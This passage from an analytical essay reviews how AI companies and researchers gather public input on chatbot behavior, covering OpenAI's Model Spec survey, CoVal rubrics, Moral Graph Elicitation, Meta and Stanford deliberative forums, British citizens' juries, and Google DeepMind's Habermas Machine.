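Participants agreed with the Spec-based rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. People thus seem to have accepted objectivity in general but disagreed about political cases, a difference that votes on principles would have hidden.

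The 80% figure depends on which responses people saw, because it is easier to agree that a one-sided rant should rank last than to choose between two careful answers. The model that applied the Spec was also trained on human preference data, so it may sometimes have agreed with participants because of that training rather than the Spec.

OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy, especially those that no user or developer can override. Its reviewers also considered risks that participants could not see from a single conversation, such as whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. For example, a participant might like one persuasive political message, but a campaign could request a million of them.

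This is a fair reason for not following the rankings automatically, but it also means that the main objections to the participants' reasons came up only after the participants had finished. The company acknowledged that people had judged each behavior in isolation, for example by considering erotica without children's safety. It called for more deliberation and expert input before making more consequential changes.

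### Turning reasons into numbers

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same study to build rubrics, lists of weighted criteria for what a good response should do or avoid. After ranking the four responses to a prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. The researchers removed unusable entries, such as "I like this", which left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

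One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Participants gave positive average ratings to two criteria that no response can fully satisfy together. One was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and the other was to include the Islamic context that helps explain why people there accept the practice. To avoid such conflicts, the researchers made a shorter version of each rubric with no more than four compatible criteria. The short version for this prompt doesn't mention religion, so an employee who read only that version would not know that anyone had raised the subject.

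In the full version, a response earns points for each criterion it meets. The weight of a criterion is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it:

weight = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The fourth root gives more weight to criteria with more raters, but the weight grows slowly. A criterion with 16 raters gets twice the weight of a criterion with one, and it would need 256 raters to get four times the weight.

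| Criterion | Raters | Average rating | Fourth root of raters | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One participant's own idea | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Moderate support from 16 people | 16 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Strong support from 16 people | 16 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Eight people rate it 10 and eight rate it −10 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

One person's criterion can therefore count as much as one that 16 people moderately support, because nobody but that person saw it. If 15 other people had rated it and been indifferent, its average would have dropped to 0.6 and its weight to about 1.3.

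The rule also gives an idea more weight when people write it separately. If five people each give a ready-made criterion a 10, its weight is about 15. If each of them writes the same idea in their own words, and the researchers keep all five versions, its total weight is 50. Someone who writes three criteria has more influence than someone who writes none, even if both care equally. Critics worry that requiring reasons favors articulate people, and this is a clear example, although writing was optional here. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that participants differ in how well they can express what they want. Showing each written criterion to a few other participants, as Polis does with statements, would remove much of the problem.

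The short rubrics avoid this arithmetic by merging duplicate criteria and counting the resulting criteria equally. But they tend to reflect the participants' dominant views, and a language model and human reviewers have to decide which criteria are duplicates and which conflict.

To see whether the rubrics captured what people want, the researchers tested them on new responses to 140 of the prompts. They recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new people, who ranked three responses per prompt: the one that had originally come first, a rewrite of it meant to satisfy more of the rubric, and a rewrite meant only to be clearer and more helpful. When two responses had different rubric scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers averaged the rankings into a single order for each prompt, the full rubrics matched it on 75% of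 pairs and the short ones on 76%.

The first figure is lower partly because people disagree with one another. If 65% of people prefer the more popular response in every pair, a rubric that always scores that response higher would match the group's overall ranking perfectly but still mispredict 35% of individual choices. So 60% is less weak than it sounds, though picking responses at random would get 50%.

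On the original responses, the rubrics matched the crowd's order on only 61% of pairs in the full version and 58% in the short one. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with the later ones, because the responses differed. The gap may exist because the rewrites were more thorough than the responses they came from. A thorough response is likely to satisfy more criteria and also to please people, even those who don't care about any of the criteria in particular.

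The rubrics let people remove a criterion they disagree with and see how the scores change, which rankings alone don't allow. This is useful even if the rubrics aren't accurate. In one example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One version of GPT-5 scored higher than another partly because it encouraged the parent to express unconditional love. Someone who thinks an assistant shouldn't promote this as a norm can delete that criterion and see which version then scores higher.

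### Interviews about values

Klingefjord and colleagues think that people's first reasons are often slogans, and that a conversation can uncover something they care about more. With funding from OpenAI, they tested a method called Moral Graph Elicitation on 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and a person asking what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

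A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked what ChatGPT should consider when answering. If a participant replied with a rule, the chatbot asked what good the rule was meant to protect, or asked for a personal story or a role model. It then summarized the participant's answer on a "values card", which listed what someone with that value would pay attention to. Participants could ask for changes to the card until they were satisfied.

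Next, participants read three short stories, also written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another. In one, a parent who used to focus on discipline learned to focus on encouraging a child's curiosity. Participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The finished "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

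The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages. It gives more weight to an arrow from a value that has received many arrows. The researchers hoped this would bring out relevant experience. On the abortion question, "informed autonomy" was the most common value among women who had considered an abortion. As more votes came in, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This result is interesting, but it covers only one value on one question.

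The team's strongest claim about political divisions is in *OpenAI x DFT*, a report it published before the paper. The team found that Republicans and Democrats came to agree on the values a chatbot should use when someone asks for advice about abortion, although they still disagreed about abortion. In a survey afterward, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, and 75% said they had gained respect for people on the other side. When participants saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% thought their value's position was fair.

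Some of the agreement probably comes from how abstract the question is. The team acknowledges that people will always disagree about exactly how a model should respond, and that they agree more about what it should consider. But a model has to respond, and two people who both want it to respect the girl's faith and her freedom to choose can still disagree about whether it should tell her that abortion is wrong.

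A transcript in the paper shows how an interview can lose a disagreement. The participant began by calling abortion murder. After several questions, the chatbot produced a card saying that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that she couldn't encourage followers of other religions, which she considered false. The chatbot assured her that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, which is hard to reconcile with the team's goal of a single model for everyone. She finally accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", but the printed card doesn't include that condition. Her objection gave a reason that is important for anyone drafting a rule about religious advice.

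The stories raise a similar concern. The researchers had GPT-4 write them so that each change of values looked like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A simple way to check would be to show half the participants a story in which the parent moves from curiosity to discipline. If most of them also thought this parent had become wiser, the votes would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than participants' views of the two values.

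Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis votes with 300 people each, one on the abortion question, and found that participants in their own method felt better represented and trusted the process more than the Polis voters did. They don't describe assigning people to the methods at random. Even with random assignment, the reasons might not explain the difference, because one group spent about 15 minutes with a chatbot that asked about their life stories and the other clicked on statements. Nobody had used a model trained on the graph, and *OpenAI x DFT* cautions that satisfaction will probably fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike.

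### What people write and what they choose

Two studies from 2026 are relevant to how much a company can learn from what people write. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Each worker had written two to five sentences about how an AI model should behave, and the answers averaged 40 words.

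Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. The question was open-ended, so these percentages show which values came to mind first, not how many people support each one. Someone who has just read an article about chatbots inventing facts, for example, is more likely to mention truth. If a survey had asked these respondents whether AI should be truthful, nearly all of them would presumably have said yes.

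The written answers show more clearly what people meant. Everyone asked for the truth, but some wanted facts backed by reliable sources or experts, others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular truths that they thought political correctness was suppressing. A rule requiring the model to follow expert consensus would please the first group and annoy the last.

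On other subjects, people disagreed openly. The table covers only those who brought the subject up.

| | Mentions | In favor | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaving like a human | 229 | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Guardrails on content | 162 | 65% | 11% | 23% |
| Influencing users' opinions | 282 | 4% | 2% | 94% |

The last row doesn't quite settle whether an assistant should share its political views. The researchers put complaints about biased models in the same category as objections to persuasion, but people can oppose both bias and persuasion and still want a direct answer when they ask. Many respondents made this kind of distinction by adding phrases such as "unless explicitly requested by the user". The companies' defaults already allow such exceptions, but respondents can't express them on a scale from 0 to 10.

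Sorting such answers takes judgment. Two people who independently sorted a tenth of them agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A company that reports how many people gave each reason should therefore have more than one person sort the answers.

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, compared people's stated reasons with their choices. They showed 50 office workers pairs of emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help with, and why. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Across 750 choices, effort best predicted what people picked, while urgency had no overall relationship with it. Yet participants put urgency first when they ranked the four factors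 at the end.

The gap between people's explanations and their choices seemed to widen with time. Participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the explanations they wrote right after choosing, but in 66% of their comments at the end. Nisbett and Wilson's theory would predict this, since a deadline is a very plausible reason for wanting help. The result also suggests that a company should ask for reasons as people judge each response, as OpenAI did, and be more skeptical of general explanations given afterward.

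Lai and colleagues then tested three simple formulas for predicting the choices.

| Formula | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type of request | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on people's stated ranking | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Based on people's choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

The researchers conclude that designers who rely on what users say about themselves will be misled. The result points that way, but the margins are small. The formula based on stated reasons did worse than equal weights by about nine choices in 750. Participants also ranked urgency barely above effort, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, and the formula turned this into a gap of ten percentage points. The formula based on choices had a further advantage because the researchers derived its weights from the same set of choices.

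The participants may have been right about urgency. It may have made people want help with routine emails and avoid it with unfamiliar ones, though these effects were not statistically significant. Such opposite effects would cancel out in the average even if urgency mattered to individuals. In any case, a worker's reason for wanting help is supposed to explain why that worker wants it, whereas a reason for or against a rule can be sound even if it didn't cause the person's rating.

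A bare vote has the opposite limitation, because it hides whether people accept the reasoning behind a rule. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people compare AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. One adviser recommended the option that fit the person's values but gave reasons that didn't. Another reasoned from the person's values but recommended the other option. A third gave both reasons and a recommendation that fit the person's values.

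When choosing an adviser to consult, people picked the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, more often than either of the others. When they considered giving the adviser a task, their preferences shifted toward the one that matched both their reasons and their preferred option. The researchers inferred each person's preferred option from a questionnaire about values instead of asking directly, so some of the "opposite" recommendations may have been what people wanted. Still, the result suggests that a company could get 70% support for a rule while many supporters reject its rationale, and those supporters might object when the company first applies that rationale to a new case.

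### Why the effect on answers is still unknown

None of these exercises randomly assigned some people to give reasons and others not to. OpenAI's survey required participants to explain every ranking, while Collective Constitutional AI let people vote without explaining. Comparing their results wouldn't isolate the effect of requiring reasons, because OpenAI had an international sample rank responses and Collective Constitutional AI had Americans vote on principles. If OpenAI's participants had only ranked the responses, their agreement with the Spec might have been 75% or 85%, and nobody can say which is more likely.

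Looking only at the rankings people made before writing doesn't solve this, because after the first prompt they knew they would have to write. The survey also required a lot of writing, with a median of about 22 minutes per prompt, so it may have appealed to people who like explaining themselves. A company that wants to know how requiring reasons affects average views, polarization and dropout still has to rely on experiments about taxes, immigration and vaccination.

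Whether reasons help the people who draft the rules is a separate question, which researchers could study using the rankings and explanations OpenAI has already published. They could run an automated search for rule changes twice, once with the explanations and once with the rankings alone, and then ask new participants which set of proposed changes they prefer. If participants liked both sets equally, the explanations would have added little despite the time they took to write.

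Finding out whether reasons change the rankings would take a new survey. With 1,000 people split into two equal groups, OpenAI could detect a fairly small difference in average ratings if everyone rated the same responses. Its 2025 survey used so many prompts that each one drew only about 17 participants, and splitting them into two groups would leave too few to detect anything but a huge effect. OpenAI would need to ask about far fewer prompts and record who quits in each group.

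## Deliberative forums and citizens' juries about AI

OpenAI's participants wrote their explanations alone and got no replies. Meta has instead asked people about AI in live discussions. Since 2022 it has held a series of Community Forums, most of them deliberative polls run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs.

### The 2023 forum on chatbots

On a weekend in October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should treat their users. They met by video in small groups with others from their own country, using software that queued speakers and prompted quiet people to talk. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compares them with a control group of 1,108 people who answered the same two surveys but weren't briefed and didn't take part in any discussion.

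Everyone in the control group had said they would be interested in attending, which makes them a better comparison than a sample of the general public. But only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. The participants were probably still keener than the control group.

Participants rated nearly all the proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). The largest shift was on whether chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service even if users are not informed. The last column of the table shows the net shift, the change among participants minus the change in the control group.

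| | Participants | Control group | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | 5.75 → 5.85 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | 4.43 → 3.98 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04 → 4.34 | 5.07 → 4.85 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 |

Participants turned against the proposal in all four countries, but so did the control groups in three of them. In Germany, about half of the apparent effect would have happened without the forum. Germany's net shift is also the only one of the four that is not statistically significant.

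Support rose for a version in which users are informed and can see and delete their chat history, with net shifts of 0.57 in Brazil, 0.33 in Germany, 0.99 in Spain and 0.51 in the United States. People seem to have objected more to the secrecy than to the use of their data, a distinction an employee could write into a rule.

Most opinions hardly moved. The researchers calculated 144 net shifts, one for each of 36 questions in each country. Thirty were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. Half of the shifts were no larger than a quarter of a point. For example, views barely changed on whether chatbots should cite a user's local media even when this contradicts the chatbot maker's values, or on whether people may use a chatbot's help in a romance if the other person knows.

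Chang and colleagues say the unchanged opinions are considered judgments too, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That may be right, but a participant who paid no attention all weekend would also give the same rating twice. A small change in the average can also hide many individual changes in opposite directions, as *Beyond Polarization* found in two of Meta's forums.

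The German results need particular caution. Before the forum, German participants and the control group already differed significantly on 13 proposals, while chance would produce about two such differences. Five of Germany's eight significant net shifts were on those 13 proposals. In four of the five, participants moved toward the control group's starting rating, and the fifth came entirely from a drop in the control group's rating. People whose first answers are unusually low or high tend to give more typical answers the second time, so the discussion may not have caused some of these shifts. The largest, on whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country, was 1.01 points, but about half of it came from an unexplained drop in the control group's rating. Brazil's shift against the secret use of past conversations is more convincing because Brazilian participants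 began below the control group and moved further away from it.

On one question, about humanlike chatbots, Spanish participants became more favorable, from 4.80 to 5.57, while Germans became less favorable, from 5.20 to 4.77. All four countries discussed the same proposals, so the organizers' material did not simply move everyone in the same direction. Perhaps participants in each country found different arguments persuasive. The researchers did not publish a net shift for this question, but when the proposal specified that the user would be informed, the Spanish net shift was a substantial 0.70.

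Some participants may also have changed their minds because they tried a chatbot. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60% before the forum to 71% after it, and the share rose by 7 to 12 points in the other countries. Finding that a chatbot is useful, or that it makes things up, could change someone's ratings regardless of the group discussion.

### Newer forums on glasses and agents

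In October 2024 Meta and Stanford held another forum, this time on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) lists the forum's two guiding questions: how agents should provide proactive, personalized experiences, and how agents and users should interact. The participants came from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

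The newest detailed results come from a November 2025 forum where 319 Americans discussed AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published them in June. The table shows some of the proposals on which opinion changed most and some on which it did not change significantly.

| Proposal | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
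| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use AI glasses there | 6.53 | 7.83 | +1.30 |
| There should be no rules for AI glasses at work or school | 3.42 | 2.29 | −1.13 |
| There should be no rules for AI glasses in public | 4.24 | 3.20 | −1.04 |
| The glasses should always be processing and decide for themselves what to capture | 3.12 | 2.35 | −0.76 |
| The user should control when the glasses process and capture | 7.95 | 8.59 | +0.65 |
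| People should decide for themselves how to use AI glasses in public | 6.76 | 7.06 | +0.30 |
| Governments should decide how people use AI glasses in public | 4.05 | 4.25 | +0.20 |
| The glasses should choose what to capture but ask permission first | 5.57 | 5.61 | +0.04 |

These changes look larger than those of 2023, but they are not adjusted for any change in the control group. That group answered both surveys, yet the lab's report compares it with the participants only before the event. In 2023, the American control group's answers to one question shifted by more than half a point without any discussion. The forum probably caused the changes of at least one point, but it may not have caused the smaller ones.

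The share who thought people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public rose from 59% to 68%. Opposition fell by only one point, while the share with no opinion fell from 11% to 2%. The average rating did not change significantly. Discussion seems to have helped people form a view here without winning over many opponents, so the rise in support alone can make it look more persuasive than it was.

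The forum had mixed effects on differences between groups. City, suburban and rural participants differed significantly on ten proposals beforehand and on two afterward. Among people with different levels of education, the number rose from one to seven. Only 14 participants, about 4% of the sample, had not finished high school, so that group's averages are very unreliable. Still, a company that uses discussion to bring people's views closer together should check whether it is also widening the differences between graduates and everyone else.

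Participants learned more about terminology than about how language models work. The share who could identify a correct description of "frontier AI" rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. This gap in knowledge may not matter much for a question about privacy at school, but it matters more for a rule whose effects depend on how a model learns.

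In all nine countries that took part between 2023 and 2025, more participants said after the discussions than before that AI had a positive impact on their lives. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. In the United States, it was 5 points in 2023 and 9 in 2025. But the share of American participants who held a positive view before the discussions fell from 50% in 2023 to 38% in 2025. The samples and wording differed somewhat, so the comparison is rough, but positive views seem to have fallen more over those two years than they rose during either weekend of deliberation.

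Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a separate forum in November 2025, in which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the project. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it.

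Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* also reports that people wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and that people in both countries preferred agents adapted to the user's culture over standardized ones. They wanted the agent to ask about the user's norms rather than guess them from location or language. OpenAI's Model Spec takes a similar position on political viewpoints, which a user may request but the model should not infer. Both summaries give participants' final opinions, which are useful for writing a rule, but not how much the discussion changed them. The lab has planned another forum with more companies for 2026.

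### Accuracy against explanation

In 2019, two British citizens' juries considered whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if doing so makes them less accurate. HERC, a health research center in Manchester, ran one jury there and the other in Coventry. Each had 18 members and lasted five days, and both had the same agenda, expert witnesses and facilitators.

The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to transplant patients, screening job applications, and deciding which offenders to send to a rehabilitation program instead of through the usual court procedure. For each use, they chose among three systems that differed in accuracy and in how well their decisions could be explained.

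Reasons played a larger part here than in most consultations. According to the Jefferson Center, an American organization that promotes citizens' juries, one expert argued for putting performance first and another for putting explanation first. The jurors then identified reasons for each priority, and what each would sacrifice, before turning to the four cases.

Jurors preferred accuracy to explanation in both medical cases, but in recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanation at least as much. *AI in Business and Society*, a later reanalysis of the juries' findings, also notes that the preference for accuracy was clear only in some settings. The jurors' reasons help explain the difference. A wrong diagnosis can do great harm, and a patient having a stroke mainly needs the right treatment. An explanation can help a rejected job applicant do better next time and help people discover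 that a system is biased.

An employee drafting a rule could apply those reasons to a case the jurors never discussed, such as an AI system that decides on loans. A rejected borrower is more like a rejected applicant than a stroke patient, so the reasons suggest that explanation should matter a lot. With only the votes, the employee would not know which comparison to make.

If a poll asked only whether AI systems should explain their decisions, most people would presumably say yes, because the question mentions no drawbacks. The jurors had to weigh explanation against its drawbacks, so their answers could differ from the poll's because of the wording, even if five days of discussion had changed nobody's mind. A fair comparison would ask the poll's respondents to choose among the same three systems in the same four cases.

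Thirty-six people are also too few to estimate national opinion. If the public were evenly split between two options, a randomly chosen jury of 18 would divide 12 to 6 or more unevenly about a quarter of the time. A second jury with the same agenda helps, because a result that appears in both cities is less likely to be an accident of who turned up. It would not reveal bias in the agenda, since both juries would use the same one.

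### Rules from community groups

Representative samples can give small communities very little voice. A group that makes up 5% of the population would have about 16 members among the 319 Americans who discussed AI glasses, scattered across many small discussion groups. Google DeepMind's STELA project, published in 2024, instead held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. Participants discussed examples of a language model's output, and the researchers used their comments to develop rules that could be compared with rules written by developers.

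The researchers concluded that discussing a model's actual outputs brings out views that people hold but might not think to state. For example, a person may not realize they want a chatbot to mention where to get help until they read a reply that leaves it out. Similarly, in OpenAI's survey, people who accepted objectivity in general disagreed about particular political answers.

Where the community rules differ from the developers' rules, the reason could be that the communities have different priorities, or that people who spend hours discussing examples together come up with different rules from people who write them at a desk. Google DeepMind could test this by having a group of developers go through the same discussions. If the developers then wrote much the same rules as the communities, the method would matter more than who took part.

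STELA is also not designed to measure opinion change. It produces a set of rules and the context behind them, and a reader cannot tell from a rule whether its supporters already held that view or formed it during the discussion.

### Who sets the questions and who acts on the answers

Skeptics of company-run forums have two main complaints. The company decides what people may discuss, and it can ignore what they conclude.

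However fair the discussion, participants in these forums could only choose among the proposals in front of them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* said the forum would gather feedback on questions the AI industry was already considering. Meta sells AI glasses, and the proposals about them concerned how they should work and who should decide how people use them, not whether a company should sell glasses that can record strangers. Meta also selected the four countries for the 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users.

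The choice of topic can also imply a goal. In July 2026 the Stanford lab held an invitation-only symposium for industry leaders and experts. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* includes among its subjects the obstacles people face in adopting AI. A skeptic would say this treats reluctance to use AI as a problem to solve, when it could be a sound conclusion. The skeptic might also point to the rise in positive views at every forum, and to the 20% of participants in the forum on glasses who agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

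The organizers have some answers to the criticism that the forums exist to produce approval. Advisory committees vet the briefings, and for the industry-wide forum they included academics and civil society groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. Participants have also reached conclusions that a technology company might not welcome. In 2023 they came to oppose the use of past conversations without users' knowledge, and in 2025 they came to oppose leaving glasses unregulated.

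A sponsor can influence a forum's result without controlling it, by choosing the options participants consider. Suppose a company's forum offers three ways for its smart glasses to record people, and participants choose the most restrictive. The company can say that its product follows the public's wishes, though some participants might have preferred a ban. One remedy is to let participants add their own proposals before the final survey. A stronger one is to have an independent body write a second agenda and randomly assign participants to one of the two, which would show how much the sponsor's choice of questions affects the conclusions.

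The companies make few promises about the second complaint. Meta says it uses the findings to "inform product and policy decisions". Before the results of the 2023 forum came out, a Meta official told the website Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", but acknowledged that the company was still working out how best to use this kind of input. Neither statement covers what would happen if participants rejected something Meta wanted to do.

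Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, notes that Meta publishes the forum results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them. This is an advantage over private market research because outsiders can compare the results with what Meta later does. But the comparison is hard if Meta never says which decisions the forum affected.

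Public bodies have the same problem. Leighninger (2026), in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy*, writes that technically excellent processes often produce thoughtful recommendations that have no effect, while more modest processes sometimes affect policy. So neither good design nor government sponsorship guarantees that a discussion will influence policy.

A company can't reasonably be expected to adopt every proposal a majority supports, because participants may not know that a proposal is illegal or would make another rule unworkable. But the company could be required to give reasons too. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes the principle behind deliberative democracy as a right of affected people to comment on a policy and to understand why it was adopted. By that standard, a company that asks a thousand people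 to justify their views should publish its reasons for rejecting any of their recommendations. It could also say in advance which decision the forum will inform and by what date it will respond.

### Assemblies outside the companies

Several projects in 2026 would give more control to people outside the AI industry. One of them, the Citizens' Track on AI, campaigns to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. In July the campaign published recommendations for the United Nations' next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

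Such a toolkit could give the companies less control over the agenda, since a town could choose its own questions. It would also make the results harder to combine. If a hundred communities discuss different questions, nobody can add up their answers as Stanford does with its ratings, and someone at the international level will have to decide what the answers have in common.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore has called for a global assembly on the pace of AI. Companies have little reason to put this question to a forum about their own products, because the answer might be that they should slow down. An assembly could set out the question clearly, but governments would have to enforce a recommendation to slow down, and the assembly would have no power over them.

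New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. They put in more than 1,000 hours in total, about 25 each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus.

The county has an advantage over Meta because it runs the services in question and its voters can remove officials who ignore the assembly. But the approval figures do not show that the residents changed their minds, because they may have favored those recommendations from the start.

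### What the shifts have in common

Only the Meta forums measured opinion in a way that lets us compare the size of the shifts. In 2023 a typical net shift was about a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale, and the largest was just over one point. Europolis, the European deliberative poll, moved views on immigration by 0.38 points on a similar scale, so opinion about AI does not seem unusually easy to change. That is a little surprising, since many participants had given these questions little thought and Fishkin's theory predicts larger shifts among such people.

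The direction of opinion change was more consistent across the forums than its size. Participants tended to become more positive about AI in general and stricter about the conditions for its use, particularly that users be informed and stay in control. They may have come to see the technology as useful and so worth regulating properly. Another possible explanation, less flattering to the forums, is that participants absorbed both views from briefings that described the benefits of AI and the standard safeguards.

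None of these exercises can separate the effect of discussion from the effect of information because, like the deliberative polls on public policy, they had no group that got the briefings and heard the experts without the discussion. Brazilians, for example, may have turned against the secret use of their conversations because another participant made a good argument, or because they had not known that a company might do it.

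The 2023 forum could have included the missing group at little extra cost. Its organizers aimed for 200 participants per country and got nearly twice as many, so they could have given half of them only the briefings and expert sessions and still had almost 200 per country in discussion groups. If ratings had a standard deviation of 3, each discussion group had ten people, and a tenth of the variation in ratings was between groups, combining the four countries would have given an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about half a point. That is enough to test whether discussion caused the largest shifts, but not whether it caused the typical one.

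## AI systems that ask for, summarize or argue people's reasons

An AI system can collect each person's reasons separately and compare them afterward, whereas organizers of a live forum have to persuade hundreds of people to give up the same weekend. In Moral Graph Elicitation, for example, a chatbot interviewed people about their values. Other systems draft a statement for a whole group or argue on behalf of someone who isn't there.

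### A mediator that writes for the group

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help people who disagree find a statement they can all accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants usually worked in groups of five but communicated only with the AI, not with one another.

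A group considering the political-opinions rule would go through these steps:

1. Each person takes five minutes to write a paragraph giving their opinion. In the experiments, the paragraphs averaged 65 words and usually included a justification.
2. A language model drafts a set of candidate statements that combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the candidates. The system combines these predictions as if it were counting the votes in a ranked-choice election.
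4. People rank the leading candidates themselves, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
5. The system uses the critiques to draft and select revised statements, and people rank those too.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes. The counting method prevents two nearly identical candidate statements from splitting the votes of people who like both. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) credit the simulated election more than the drafting with producing statements that people endorsed.

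To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups and made one member of each group its mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for popular statements. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, a modest margin over amateur mediators. The mediators' statements were also shorter, averaging 105 words against the AI's 126. Length affected people's rankings, but the AI's statements still got more endorsement after the researchers adjusted for it. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer than the mediators', but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

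The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's. A group of five that splits 3 to 2 scores 20 points, and one that splits 4 to 1 scores 60. Scores rose by about 8 points on average, roughly as if one person in one of every five groups had switched to the larger side. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

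A further 372 people rated one another's written opinions but never saw a group statement, and their groups ended as divided as they began. This suggests that working on a shared statement brought people together in a way that exchanging reasons alone did not. The AI may not have been essential, because the researchers saw divisions narrow similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. Everyone gave a written opinion, so the experiments don't show what would have happened if people had only voted.

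On average, the system gave minority opinions at least as much weight as their share of the group. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions got a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised after they had written critiques. Participants' own views still drifted toward the majority, which grew in about 30% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

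Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who resembled the UK population. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no briefing or experts to cause these shifts, but facts in the participants' own paragraphs may have caused them.

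### Objections to the Habermas Machine

Some critics think the system has the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the theorist Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus. On the political-opinions rule, for example, a group might endorse "Assistants should handle political questions with care", which is too vague for an employee to use. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because the description is fair.

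The same review cites Palomo Hernández, who objects that the designers' technical choices contain hidden judgments about what deliberation is for. Suppose four people would rate a statement 9 out of 10 and a fifth would rate it 1, while all five would rate a blander statement 6. The first statement has the higher average, 7.4 against 6, but a system that protects the least satisfied person would pick the second. Either choice is defensible, but participants might never learn that the designers had made it.

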